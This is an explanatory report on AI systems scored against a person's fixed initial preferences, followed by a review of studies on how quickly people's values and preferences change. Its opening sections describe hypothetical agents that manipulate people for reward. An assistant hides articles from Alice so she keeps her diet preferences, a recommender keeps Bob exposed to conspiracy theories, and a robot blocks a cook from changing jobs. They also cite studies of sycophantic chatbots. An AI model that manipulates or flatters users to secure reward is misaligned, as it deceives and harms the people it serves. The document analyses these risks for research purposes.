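An agent scored by a person's starting preferences can lose points when that person changes their mind. Alice's assistant would lose five points over ten dinners if she stopped caring about her health, so it could give up almost five points elsewhere to keep her caring and still score higher. If it also chose what she read, it could leave out any article that might make her question her diet, and she might never notice.

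Carroll and colleagues call it reward lock-in when an agent keeps a person in one preference state because it gets more reward that way. They adapted the term from value lock-in, which concerns whole societies.

### Bob as a conspiracy theorist from the start

In the conspiracy example, suppose Bob is already influenced when the developer records his preferences. Each step with exposure to conspiracy theories then scores +100 and each step without exposure scores −100, so over three steps constant exposure scores 300 and doing nothing scores −300.

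Bob needs only one step without exposure to recover, but the agent never allows him one. Carroll and colleagues then suppose he has a small chance of recovering anyway. If he recovers before the second step, he would rather be left alone (+10) than exposed again (−100). The agent still uses the original record of his preferences, in which exposure is 200 points better, so it exposes him and he is a conspiracy theorist again by the third step. Recording his preferences again at that point may not help, because he would ask for more exposure.

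Bob's relapse is a side effect of the agent's actions. His starting preferences reward the exposure itself, regardless of what he believes, so the agent would continue even if the material no longer affected him.

A more realistic case is the therapy chatbot trained on its user's current preferences. If the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, Carroll and colleagues expect the chatbot to encourage those patterns, even if he would have questioned them later.

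Lock-in can also seem helpful. When Diana, the woman with the AI personal trainer, is energised, she wants it to push her to exercise even when she is tired and would object. A trainer scored by what she wants when energised would push her whenever she was too tired to want to exercise. Some people would pay for such a trainer, and Carroll and colleagues consider its behaviour hard to assess.

### The cook and the onion

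The agent has a stronger motive when a person's new preferences would change what they do. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with *Overcooked*, the soup-making game from the previous section, in which a robot now works with a human cook who has preferences about the work:

$$R_\theta = \Delta_{\text{score}} + \theta \cdot [\text{onion delivered}] + (1-\theta) \cdot [\text{plate delivered}]$$

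Here $\Delta_{\text{score}}$ is the change in the game score, and each bracket equals 1 when the cook does that job and 0 otherwise. Delivering an onion means putting it in a pot, and delivering a plate means serving a finished soup. A soup needs three onions and one plate, and serving it adds 25 points.

Doing a job makes the cook enjoy it more. Each onion moves $\theta$ halfway to 1, and each plate halves it:

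$$\text{onion: } \theta \to \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{plate: } \theta \to \tfrac{1}{2}\theta$$

The cook starts at $\theta = 0$, caring only about plates and the score. One day the cook wanders into a corner with onions and could easily drop one into a pot on the way back. This would raise the score, but it would also move $\theta$ to 1/2. For each soup, the onion job is worth $3\theta$ to the cook and the plate job is worth $1-\theta$. The cook prefers the onion job once $\theta$ is above 1/4, so dropping in that one onion would change the cook's favourite job.

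The starting preferences give one point for each plate the cook delivers and nothing for onions. If the cook switches to onions and the robot serves the soup instead, the robot's total falls by one point per soup. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the robot would therefore stop the cook from picking up the onion or putting it in the pot.

The robot has more reason to hold the cook back in a longer game. Suppose that $N$ soups remain and that the cook would stick to onions after the first one. If the team can make just as many soups without the onion, blocking it gains the robot $N$ points. If the team makes one fewer soup, the robot also loses that soup's 25 points and the point for its plate. Blocking then gains $N - 26$ points, so the robot should interfere only when more than 26 soups remain.

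The robot could also let the cook deliver the onion, then block the onions until the cook had served two soups. That would lower $\theta$ from 1/2 to 1/8, and the cook would prefer plates again. Under the real-time objective, the robot might instead block the plates until the cook learned to like onions, because each soup needs more onions than plates.

Carroll and colleagues reasoned through this scenario but did not train a robot to play this version of the game. The example therefore shows why an agent might keep a person from changing their mind, but not how readily one would learn to do so.

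### Lock-in, change or indifference

The cook's case and Charlie's differ in how the person's behaviour after the change affects the original goals. As before, $V(\theta)$ is the average total, as scored by the starting preferences, if the person acts on $\theta$. Suppose the person's preferences might change from $\theta_0$ to $\theta'$.

| Effect of the changed person's behaviour on the original goals | In symbols | What the agent gains from | Example |
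|---|---|---|---|
| Hurts them | $V(\theta') < V(\theta_0)$ | Preventing or reversing the change (lock-in) | The cook takes up onions and serves fewer plates |
| Helps them | $V(\theta') > V(\theta_0)$ | Causing the change | Charlie drinks the 2 units he wanted only once he aims for 3 |
| Does not affect them | $V(\theta') = V(\theta_0)$ | Neither (indifference) | A stranger persuades natural Bob that the moon landings were faked |

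In the first two cases, the agent interferes only if the difference is greater than what it would lose by interfering. In the third case, its other actions can still change people or keep them from changing as a side effect, as happened to the clickbait user and to influenced Bob.

An agent can also change someone first and lock them in afterwards. If Charlie relaxed after the persuasion and aimed for 2 units of water again, he would drink too little. The agent therefore now has a reason to keep him anxious, even though he did not start out that way and his initial preferences did not cover being anxious.

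Kanwal and Tran list preference lock-in among the failures of alignment, alongside manipulation and belief distortion. They would let people's preferences about their own preferences limit how far a system may shift them. Such a limit would rule out lock-in only if the shift were measured against what the person's preferences would have been without the system. If it were measured from the person's initial preferences, an agent that kept those preferences fixed would cause no shift and so stay within the limit.

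### Do recommenders narrow people's tastes?

The studies below show whether existing systems narrow people's tastes or reinforce their views, and they give some evidence about why. None of them tested how a system trained on a fixed record of one person's preferences behaves as that person changes.

A two-week experiment on Spotify directly measured narrowing in individual users. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed the results for 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten suggested podcasts. For one group, a neural network chose them using each person's music history. The other group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

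Personalised suggestions increased podcast listening by 28.90%. Among people who played at least one podcast, they also reduced the variety of categories each person heard by 11.51%. Personalisation changed which people chose to listen, and this could explain part of the reduction. But the researchers also estimated a drop in variety for people who would have listened with or without personalised suggestions.

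Variety was also 3.31% lower in parts of the app that the experiment had not altered. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the recommendations may have affected what people looked for on their own. But those parts include the user's library, so the difference could also come from people returning there to podcasts they had found through recommendations.

Spotify chose both sets of suggestions from data collected before the experiment and did not update them. Keeping the suggestions fixed cannot explain the narrowing, because the comparison group's were fixed too. The difference came from personalisation in a system designed only to increase listening.

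Other evidence on recommenders is mixed. Holtz and colleagues cite one experiment with online news in which personalisation narrowed what individuals read, and another in which recommendations left the variety of each person's choices unchanged or increased it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that if Netflix switched to random recommendations, engagement would fall by 16% and the diversity of viewing would hardly increase.

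*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users in which better recommendations moved viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. The researchers all worked for Netflix. Their result covers the audience as a whole, so it doesn't show whether individual tastes narrowed. On Spotify, listeners became more different from one another while each person's listening became less varied.

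People can also have narrow tastes for a day without being stuck with them. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) finds that TikTok users spend much of each day on a few topics, but the topics change often and users' interests never settle.

A recommender can narrow the range of what a person consumes even if it keeps updating its model of their preferences. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes a simulation in which users' choices depended on both their own tastes and the recommendations. The recommender periodically retrained on those choices, so its earlier recommendations helped produce its new training data. When users followed recommendations at a constant rate, the variety of what each person consumed fell over time with every recommender and dataset the researchers used.

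A system that learns this way can also miss what a person would like. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform in which celebrities told late-night viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in 2022, the platform made these videos more likely to appear in some users' feeds between 1 and 5 a.m. Those users spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night and 2.18% more overall than a control group, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign.

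Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the feed had been showing some users too little celebrity content to reveal that they liked it. The campaign supplied the missing evidence, and the feed then changed. Until then, the feed had kept these users away from something they wanted, as lock-in might, but it was not rewarded for doing so. It was learning from responses to videos it had selected itself. A recommender scored by a frozen record would not have been rewarded for changing, even after the campaign.

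### Do assistants reinforce what users already think?

An assistant could also keep someone from changing their mind by agreeing with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy, and an assistant that remembers a user's views has more of them to agree with.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 US college students for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which readers of an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong.

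| Model | Sycophantic replies with no information about the user | Change when given a profile of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |

Jain and colleagues also tested whether two of the models adapted their explanations of political topics to the user. Users rated the explanations about 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to their own views on a four-point scale, but only when the model had inferred those views correctly.

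The profile was a stored record of the user, but nobody had trained the models to satisfy it. Giving the first three models the full conversations instead of the profile increased sycophancy by only 2 to 12 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may have mattered more than the information about the user.

Studies of factual questions have produced mixed evidence about the effect of such records. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) used artificial conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. Across three memory systems and five models, sycophancy was higher when the model relied on extracted memories than when it had the earlier chat itself. But *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that, for eight of nine models, personalisation did not significantly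 change how often they agreed with a user's false belief.

An assistant may also treat someone as unchanged because it handles its memories badly, even if it has no incentive to keep the person the same. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information conflicted with an older memory. Models could identify a memory as out of date and still fail to apply the update, particularly when the question assumed that the old information was true.

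An AI's agreement matters for lock-in only if it affects what people later think or do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, even one interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict. In an earlier version of the paper, people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right than people who talked to a non-sycophantic one. That comparison can't show whether the first group would have been less sure of themselves without any AI.

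In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, on matters such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot before deciding, while others had no AI. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet the decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together with this chatbot than without AI.

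A more sycophantic version of the chatbot weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the replies and allowed for the flattery. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, it found no effect of standard models on attitudes, though explicitly sycophantic models sometimes shifted them.

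These results are evidence against the idea that a flattering assistant necessarily hardens people's views. But each chat in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was about a single decision, and the chatbot had nothing to gain from the participant's later choices. Alice's assistant would have years to influence her and a reason to discourage her from changing her mind.

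## How fast do people's preferences and values change?

If Alice's preferences rarely changed on their own, her assistant would have little change to resist, and a record of her initial preferences would stay accurate for years. Researchers study how preferences change by asking the same people the same questions again, sometimes decades later. Most of the data predate AI assistants, so they give a rough idea of the inaction baseline in real people, but they don't show whether a change was for the better.

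### Telling change from noise

The usual measure is the test-retest correlation, $r(t)$, between people's answers on one occasion and their answers $t$ years later. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same standing relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the later ones.

A low correlation can mean that people changed, but it can also mean that the questionnaire is noisy. People misread questions, waver between a 4 and a 5, or answer differently in a bad mood. Suppose a person's score is their real preference, $p_t$, plus a random error. The reliability of the measure, $\rho$, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people. The errors on two occasions have nothing to do with each other, so they lower the correlation by the same factor whatever the interval:

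$$r(t) = \rho \cdot \text{corr}(p_0, p_t)$$

Now suppose that people's real preferences have a correlation of $s$ with those of the year before, and that change continues at the same rate. Over $t$ years, the correlation between real preferences is then $s^t$, which gives a simple model:

$$r(t) = \rho\, s^t$$

For example, if a measure has a reliability of 0.8 and a five-year correlation of 0.6, the yearly stability is

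$$s = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.8}\right)^{1/5} \approx 0.94$$

Someone who ignored the noise would get 0.90 instead. This small difference compounds, so after ten years the correlation between real preferences would be 0.56 with the right figure and 0.36 with the wrong one.

A single retest can't separate $\rho$ from $s$, so researchers need at least two intervals, one of them preferably short. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) describes an early study by the psychologist Kelly, who recruited engaged couples in the 1930s and gave them follow-up questionnaires twenty years later. For one set of value scales, his results can be compared with one-year retests of the same scales. Even allowing for noise, the couples' values were not perfectly stable.

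Noise also limits how accurate a record is on the day someone makes it. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between one recorded score and the person's real preference $t$ years later is $\sqrt{\rho}\, s^t$. In the example, the correlation is 0.89 at the start and 0.67 after five years. Noise lowers the correlation by about as much as two years of change in the person's preferences.

Correlations measure rank order, so they miss any change that everyone shares. If everyone came to value security one point more, the correlation would stay at 1, but every old record would be a point too low. The average can also stay the same while individuals change. *Instability of willingness to accept life sustaining treatments* followed 206 patients for a year and found no change in the proportion willing to accept such treatment, but about two-thirds of the patients changed their preferences at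 least once.

### Basic values

Psychologists use "values" for abstract ideals that guide people's lives, such as security, achievement or caring for others. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 from 2008 to 2020 and measured nine values seven times. The average correlation between people's scores on the same value was 0.53 when measured one year apart and 0.44 when measured twelve years apart.

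Putting these two figures into the model gives a yearly stability of 0.98 and a reliability of 0.54. People's real values at the start and end of the twelve years would then correlate at about 0.81. A single record of a value would correlate with the real one at 0.74 on the first day and 0.60 at the end, so error in the questionnaire would lower the correlation more than twelve years of change in people's values.

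That estimate probably counts some real change as noise. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, cite earlier studies with average retest correlations of 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years. With a yearly stability of 0.98, a correlation of 0.75 would have fallen only to about 0.73 in that time. The figures come from different samples, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that values fluctuate over months around something steadier. A better model lets only a share $c$ of the real differences between people change:

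$$r(t) = \rho\left[(1-c) + c\, s^t\right]$$

When $c = 1$, this reduces to the simple model. If $\rho = 0.8$ and $c = 0.3$, the correlation falls and levels off near 0.56. Two retests are too few to estimate all three quantities.

Age makes a clear difference to the raw correlations.

| People | Interval | Correlation between the two measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56, depending on the value |
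| 270 people aged 20 to 28 at the start | First 4 years | 0.69 |
| The same 270 people | Next 4 years | 0.77 |
| Dutch Millennials | 12 years | 0.34 |
| Dutch baby boomers | 12 years | 0.47 |

The first row comes from *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, the next two from *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016), and the Dutch rows from Leijen and colleagues. No measure has a reliability above 1, so the yearly stability of the people in their twenties must have been at least 0.91 in the first four years and 0.94 in the next four.

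The raw correlations aren't comparable across studies because the studies used different questionnaires. The people in their twenties had a higher correlation after four years than the mostly older Dutch sample had after one, but the Dutch questionnaire was probably noisier.

Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, measured the values of 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and found that the values people considered more important tended to be more stable. A record of what matters most to Alice may therefore stay accurate longer than a record of the many smaller things an assistant would also need to know.

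### Changing people and changing generations

A survey that finds young people value excitement more than old people do can't show whether people value it less as they age or whether the generations always differed. Leijen and colleagues could partly separate these explanations because they followed the same people over time.

At the start, Millennials rated stimulation (excitement and novelty) 0.98 points higher than the oldest generation did, relative to their other values. Their rating then fell faster than the oldest generation's, narrowing the gap by 0.054 points a year to about a third of a point after twelve years, so much of the original difference looks like an effect of age. Millennials also started out 0.55 points higher on hedonism (pleasure), but that gap didn't close. An assistant set up for a 20-year-old in 2008 might have needed to revise its record of her taste for excitement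 but not of her taste for pleasure.

These results come only from people who answered every survey, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu point out that such people may differ from everyone else. They analysed 10,860 adults from the same Dutch panel, including people who took part only once or twice, and again found the fastest change in early adulthood. Average changes were small. The importance of universalism (concern for all people) rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, or about a fifth of a standard deviation in a decade. Stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015 a year, and three of the seven values showed no significant average change.

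Smallenbroek and Stanciu also report that about half of the variation in their data was within individuals, but that includes noise and passing moods. Differences in how steadily individuals rose or fell over the years explained only 1% to 2% of the variance, so little of the variation follows a steady personal trend.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found that people's values in Germany kept changing up to about age 40, though more slowly than in youth. It used an 18-year study of 1,209 peace activists and a 26-year study of the general population. As people got older, they cared more about other people, safety and tradition, and less about success and power.

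### Political and moral attitudes

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, dropped the question. Support may have fallen because many people changed their minds, or because older people died and younger people with different views replaced them.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested two accounts of what happens inside individuals. Under "active updating", each change becomes the new starting point for the next answer. Under "settled dispositions", people drift from a fixed view and come back. To tell these apart, the researchers needed three answers, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, from each person:

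$$\mathbb{E}[y_3] = \alpha + \phi\beta y_2 + (1-\phi)\beta y_1$$

The key parameter is $\phi$, the weight on the more recent answer. Suppose someone answers 2 and then 4 on a five-point scale, with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. If the change was lasting, $\phi$ is 1 and the best guess for the third answer is 4. If both answers were temporary departures from a settled view, $\phi$ is 0.5 and the best guess is 3.

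Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions from the survey that the same people answered three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and most of the rest showed only weak signs. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people than older people, and in public behaviour, such as going to church, than in private attitudes. They conclude that most change in public opinion comes from one generation replacing another.

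Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the analysis with a method that used all three answers more fully. They tested each question separately in each of three groups of participants, for a total of 536 tests. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the tests and active updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Updating fitted better in all three groups for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, going to a bar, and having a gun at home. The gun result is some evidence that the method works, because a gun stays in the home until someone gets rid of it, so a change in the answer should last.

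Someone with a "settled" view may give a different answer every time, as long as the changes don't last. The method can show whether enough people made a lasting change for it to be detected, but not how many did.

A four-year window is a serious limitation. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) criticizes short panel studies for concluding that lasting change is rare, when longer ones find change after major life transitions. It uses six long-running panels to develop a model that allows for both early influences and later change.

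The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. With a yearly stability of 0.98, the estimate from the Dutch values data, a test-retest correlation would drop by only about 3% between the second year and the fourth, which a short panel could easily miss. Over forty years, though, the same rate would lower the correlation between people's real preferences at the start and at the end to about 0.5. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* similarly attributes the dispute to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much. It summarizes the field as finding that people sometimes make large shifts, but that lasting change in adulthood is slow for most attitudes and practices.

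### Risk and patience

An assistant that manages someone's money needs to know how much risk that person is willing to take. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. It used the three-part model above, with separate terms for reliability, the share of differences that can change, and the speed of change.

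| How researchers measure risk preference | Reliability | Average correlation with other measures of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Asking how willing people are to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Asking how often they do risky things, such as drinking | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Giving them a task, such as choosing between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The pattern of lasting change was similar for all three types of measure, so they differ mainly in how noisy they are. If a developer recorded someone's choices in a typical lottery task, the record would correlate only about 0.5 ($\sqrt{0.25}$) with whatever the task measures, even on the same day. Most of the self-report measures had one question, and Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures with several questions were considerably more reliable.

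Reliability also varied with the topic. Among measures of how often people do things, reliability was 0.91 for smoking and 0.18 for ethically risky behaviour. Smoking is easy to count, but it reflects addiction as well as a taste for risk.

A more basic problem is that different types of risk-preference measure barely agree. Their correlations were around 0.1 or lower, and the measures' unreliability explained little of the disagreement. Someone who says they love risk may play a lottery task cautiously, and both results may be accurate. A developer would have to decide whether to record what people say about risk or how they act in such tasks before asking how long the record stays accurate.

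There is less evidence on patience, meaning how people trade a smaller reward now against a larger one later. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) measured the risk and time preferences of 2,266 people every day. Patience and risk aversion moved from day to day with the number of COVID-19 hospitalisations in the country, although averages over longer periods looked stable. Kanwal and Tran survey research showing that hunger and arousal can also change how impatient people are and how they judge risks. These findings don't give a yearly rate of change, but they are a reason not to trust a record from a single day.

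### Wishes about life-sustaining treatment

Doctors have a practical need to know how long a patient's recorded wishes stay accurate, and two systematic reviews have seemingly opposite findings on this.

Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found that more than 70% of preferences were stable in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. Wishes to refuse treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it, and people who had discussed and recorded their wishes beforehand (advance care planning) were more consistent.

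*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 more recent studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to make decisions when the time comes, instead of relying on documents.

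Part of the difference comes from how researchers count. The newer review counted patients who changed at least once, a number that can only rise with more interviews. Among its better studies, each additional interview was associated with about 7 percentage points more patients changing. Murali and colleagues take this as a sign that wishes are highly changeable and that infrequent interviews miss changes. Random errors in patients' answers would produce the same pattern. If patients never changed their minds but gave the wrong answer one time in ten, 18% would seem to have changed after two interviews and 52% after seven.

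Some of the change is surely real. *The stability of treatment preferences among patients* asked 104 people with advanced cancer whether they preferred care that would prolong their life or keep them comfortable. After one month, 81% gave the same answer, and 68% never changed during a follow-up of up to three months. Fewer than half of the patients were still in the study by the third month, so more might have changed if everyone had stayed. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) followed 85 people in Spain aged 65 or over and found that 86% had the same preferences after 18 months.

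Far fewer people report a change when researchers ask whether they have changed their minds. In *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018) followed more than 5,000 Dutch people with advance directives for six years. Among those who had recently been through an illness, a death in the family or another major event, about 97% to 98% said their wishes were the same or stronger. These people felt strongly enough to write a directive, which only 7% of Dutch people do, and they may also have forgotten what they used to think. In each 18-month period, 6% to 10% of members in one of the study's two associations altered a directive or wrote a new one, although some may only have been clarifying it.

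The figure for living wills falls in between. Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, studied 5,646 older Americans who had reported twice on whether their living will asked doctors to limit treatment. Over eight years, 700 of them (12%) changed their answer. But people who change their minds don't always update their living wills.

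### When change happens

The evidence of change is clearest for young people. Correlations between people's earlier and later values are lowest in adolescence, lasting changes in attitudes are more common among younger adults, and self-reported willingness to take risks is most stable in middle age. Some studies find a small decline in stability among the oldest people.

The evidence about illness is less consistent. Murali and colleagues found links between changes in patients' wishes and their health, their mood and how well they understood their prognosis. In one study, recently hospitalized patients were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients in poor health were more likely to switch to wanting to die in an institution. The older review found no consistent relationship with health. Illness may often change what people want, but not in a predictable direction.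 If so, a developer couldn't correct an old record just by knowing that the person was ill.

Studies that Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite have found that values change when people migrate or bring up children. But *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (2019), a review of 25 adult samples, found small average changes and moderate to high stability in rank order, even through potentially life-changing transitions. These findings can both be true, because if becoming a parent makes nearly everyone care more about security, new parents still keep their places relative to one another.

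The timing of such changes can also vary between generations. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe German data from the 1990s in which the importance people placed on family peaked at around age 30 and had declined by about age 60. In data from 2004 and 2008, it stayed fairly steady after the peak.

Even a large shock may change people's values very little. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* compared two surveys and found that the average change in four broad groups of values was at most 0.11 standard deviations, with correlations between the surveys of 0.71 to 0.78. Daily measures of patience changed with the hospital numbers during the same pandemic, so the same event can affect the trade-offs people make today while barely changing their values.

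### Do people see it coming?

If people could predict how they would change, they could allow for it when giving instructions. The best-known evidence that they can't is *The End of History Illusion* (2013), by the psychologists Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson. They asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years or would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more change in the past than they expected in the future. In one experiment, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see, today, the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

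The main comparison was of some people's predictions with other people's memories. Nobody in that comparison made a prediction and then reported ten years later how much they had changed, so some of the gap could come from people exaggerating their past changes.

For statistical reasons, people can also seem to underestimate how much they will change when they only don't know the direction. Suppose someone knows that her love of jazz is equally likely to rise or fall by two points over ten years. Her best guess for her future rating is today's rating, which looks like a prediction of no change, but ten years later she will correctly report a change of two points. The concert result is harder to explain this way, because people who expected their tastes to change in an unknown direction should still have offered less for a distant ticket. They may have assumed that today's favourite band would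 at least remain a good one.

Murali and colleagues use a related idea to help explain why patients' wishes change: projection bias, the tendency to assume that present preferences will persist even when health and mood change. A healthy person may reject a treatment because she can't imagine wanting to live with the illness, then find once she is ill that she does want to. The reviewed studies are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly, because they recorded what patients wanted, not what patients expected to want later.

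Whether people are under an illusion or simply uncertain may not matter much for the initial-preference objective, because either way Alice's first instructions are unlikely to be a good guide to the person she will be in ten years.

### How long a record lasts

The table lists the records in order of how long they seem to stay accurate, longest first. The order is a rough judgement, because the studies used different measures and few corrected for noise.

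| Kind of preference | How long a record seems to last | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic values in adults | Over a decade, with an estimated correlation of 0.81 between real values twelve years apart (Leijen and colleagues) | Covers only people who answered every survey, and may treat short-term change as noise |
| Political and moral attitudes in adults | At least four years for most questions (Vaisey and Kiley) | Too short to detect slow change, and can't show how many people changed |
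| Self-reported willingness to take risks | Probably years, but the record is noisy from the start (Bagaïni and colleagues) | Different measures of risk preference barely agree |
| Treatment wishes of older people in general | Often 18 months or more, with 86% unchanged in the Spanish study | Only 85 people, and two interviews can miss changes in between |
| Basic values in adolescents | Under three years for some values | The correlations of 0.30 to 0.56 include noise |
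| Treatment wishes of seriously ill people | Sometimes only weeks or months | Repeated interviews make noise look like change |
| Patience and risk choices on a given day | Partly out of date within days | Daily data from a pandemic, with no long-term rate |

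## How quickly does a fixed AI target go out of date?

A fixed model of a person's preferences could start making mistakes within days, even if her values change slowly. Suppose a developer records Alice's preferences, and the model predicts that she will want a salad, but she orders pasta. Her preferences may have changed since the developer asked, or the record may have been inaccurate from the start. The situation may also be new to the model, for example if the developer only asked about dinners at home and Alice is at a wedding.

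Each cause needs a different remedy. If Alice has changed, the developer needs a new record. If the record was noisy, the developer should have asked more questions on the first day, and a new record of the same length would be just as noisy. If the situation is new, the developer needs to ask about situations of that kind.

A developer could estimate how much each cause contributes. Let $E_{\text{old}}(t)$ be the share of predictions that are wrong at time $t$ on the kinds of question the record covers, and $E_{\text{new}}(t)$ the share that are wrong on other kinds. Then

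$$E_{\text{new}}(t) = \underbrace{E_{\text{old}}(0)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{E_{\text{old}}(t) - E_{\text{old}}(0)}_{\text{the person changed}} + \underbrace{E_{\text{new}}(t) - E_{\text{old}}(t)}_{\text{the situation is new}}$$

Suppose the model gets 18% of familiar questions wrong on the first day and 22% a year later, when it also gets 35% of unfamiliar ones wrong. Of those 35 points, noise accounts for 18, changes in Alice's preferences for 4 and new situations for 13. These labels are approximate, because the 18 points also include any errors the model makes because it is too simple to describe Alice.

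### Choosing between kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied the first two causes. They showed people pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs. The same six pairs came up twice in every session, with the features and the two patients in random order to make the pairs harder to recognise.

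The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Only 132 completed all five sessions, which took them just over eight days on average.

The first measure, response stability, is the share of times a person gave their usual answer to a repeated pair. Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten would score 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were steadiest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Two answers to the same pair disagree more often than these percentages suggest. If someone departs from their usual answer one time in five, two of their answers picked at random will differ about a third of the time.

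The second measure, model stability, concerns how people seemed to weigh the features. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs. If two models agree on a share $p_{\text{obs}}$ of the pairs and would agree on $p_{\text{exp}}$ by chance,

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

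Two models that agree on 85% of pairs score 0.7 when chance agreement is 50%. Stability was lower when more time separated the two sessions, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Neither measure alone separates change from noise. The first pools answers given minutes apart with answers given days apart. The second depends on models fitted to only 60 answers, so two sessions could produce different models even if the person hadn't changed. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability isn't just random, because people were less stable on pairs they found difficult and when they relied on more features. But noise would also make answers less stable on difficult pairs. In the kind of model they used, a person with fixed priorities chooses the patient they favour about 95% of the time when the gap between the patients is 3 units, and chooses each patient half the time when there is no gap.

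### How much worse did the models get?

Keswani and colleagues split people at the median on both measures. The most stable group had 147 people and the least stable had 153, with about 50 in each of the two mixed groups. When they trained a small neural network for each person to predict that person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The difference was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, but this model made more errors than the individual ones in every group.

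To test whether predictions got worse over time, researchers trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable group, errors clearly increased with the number of questions since training in three of four tests, and the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance. Noise alone wouldn't make errors keep growing, so this is some evidence that people really changed, though increasing tiredness could produce the same pattern.

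The error rate rose only slightly over time. According to a regression in the paper, a model trained on the first session would be wrong about 27% of the time for the least stable group after ten more questions, and about 31% after 240, when the fifth session ended a week or so later. For the most stable group, the figures would be about 15% and 17%. (These calculations assume the regression uses natural logarithms.) The least stable people were therefore much harder to predict from the beginning.

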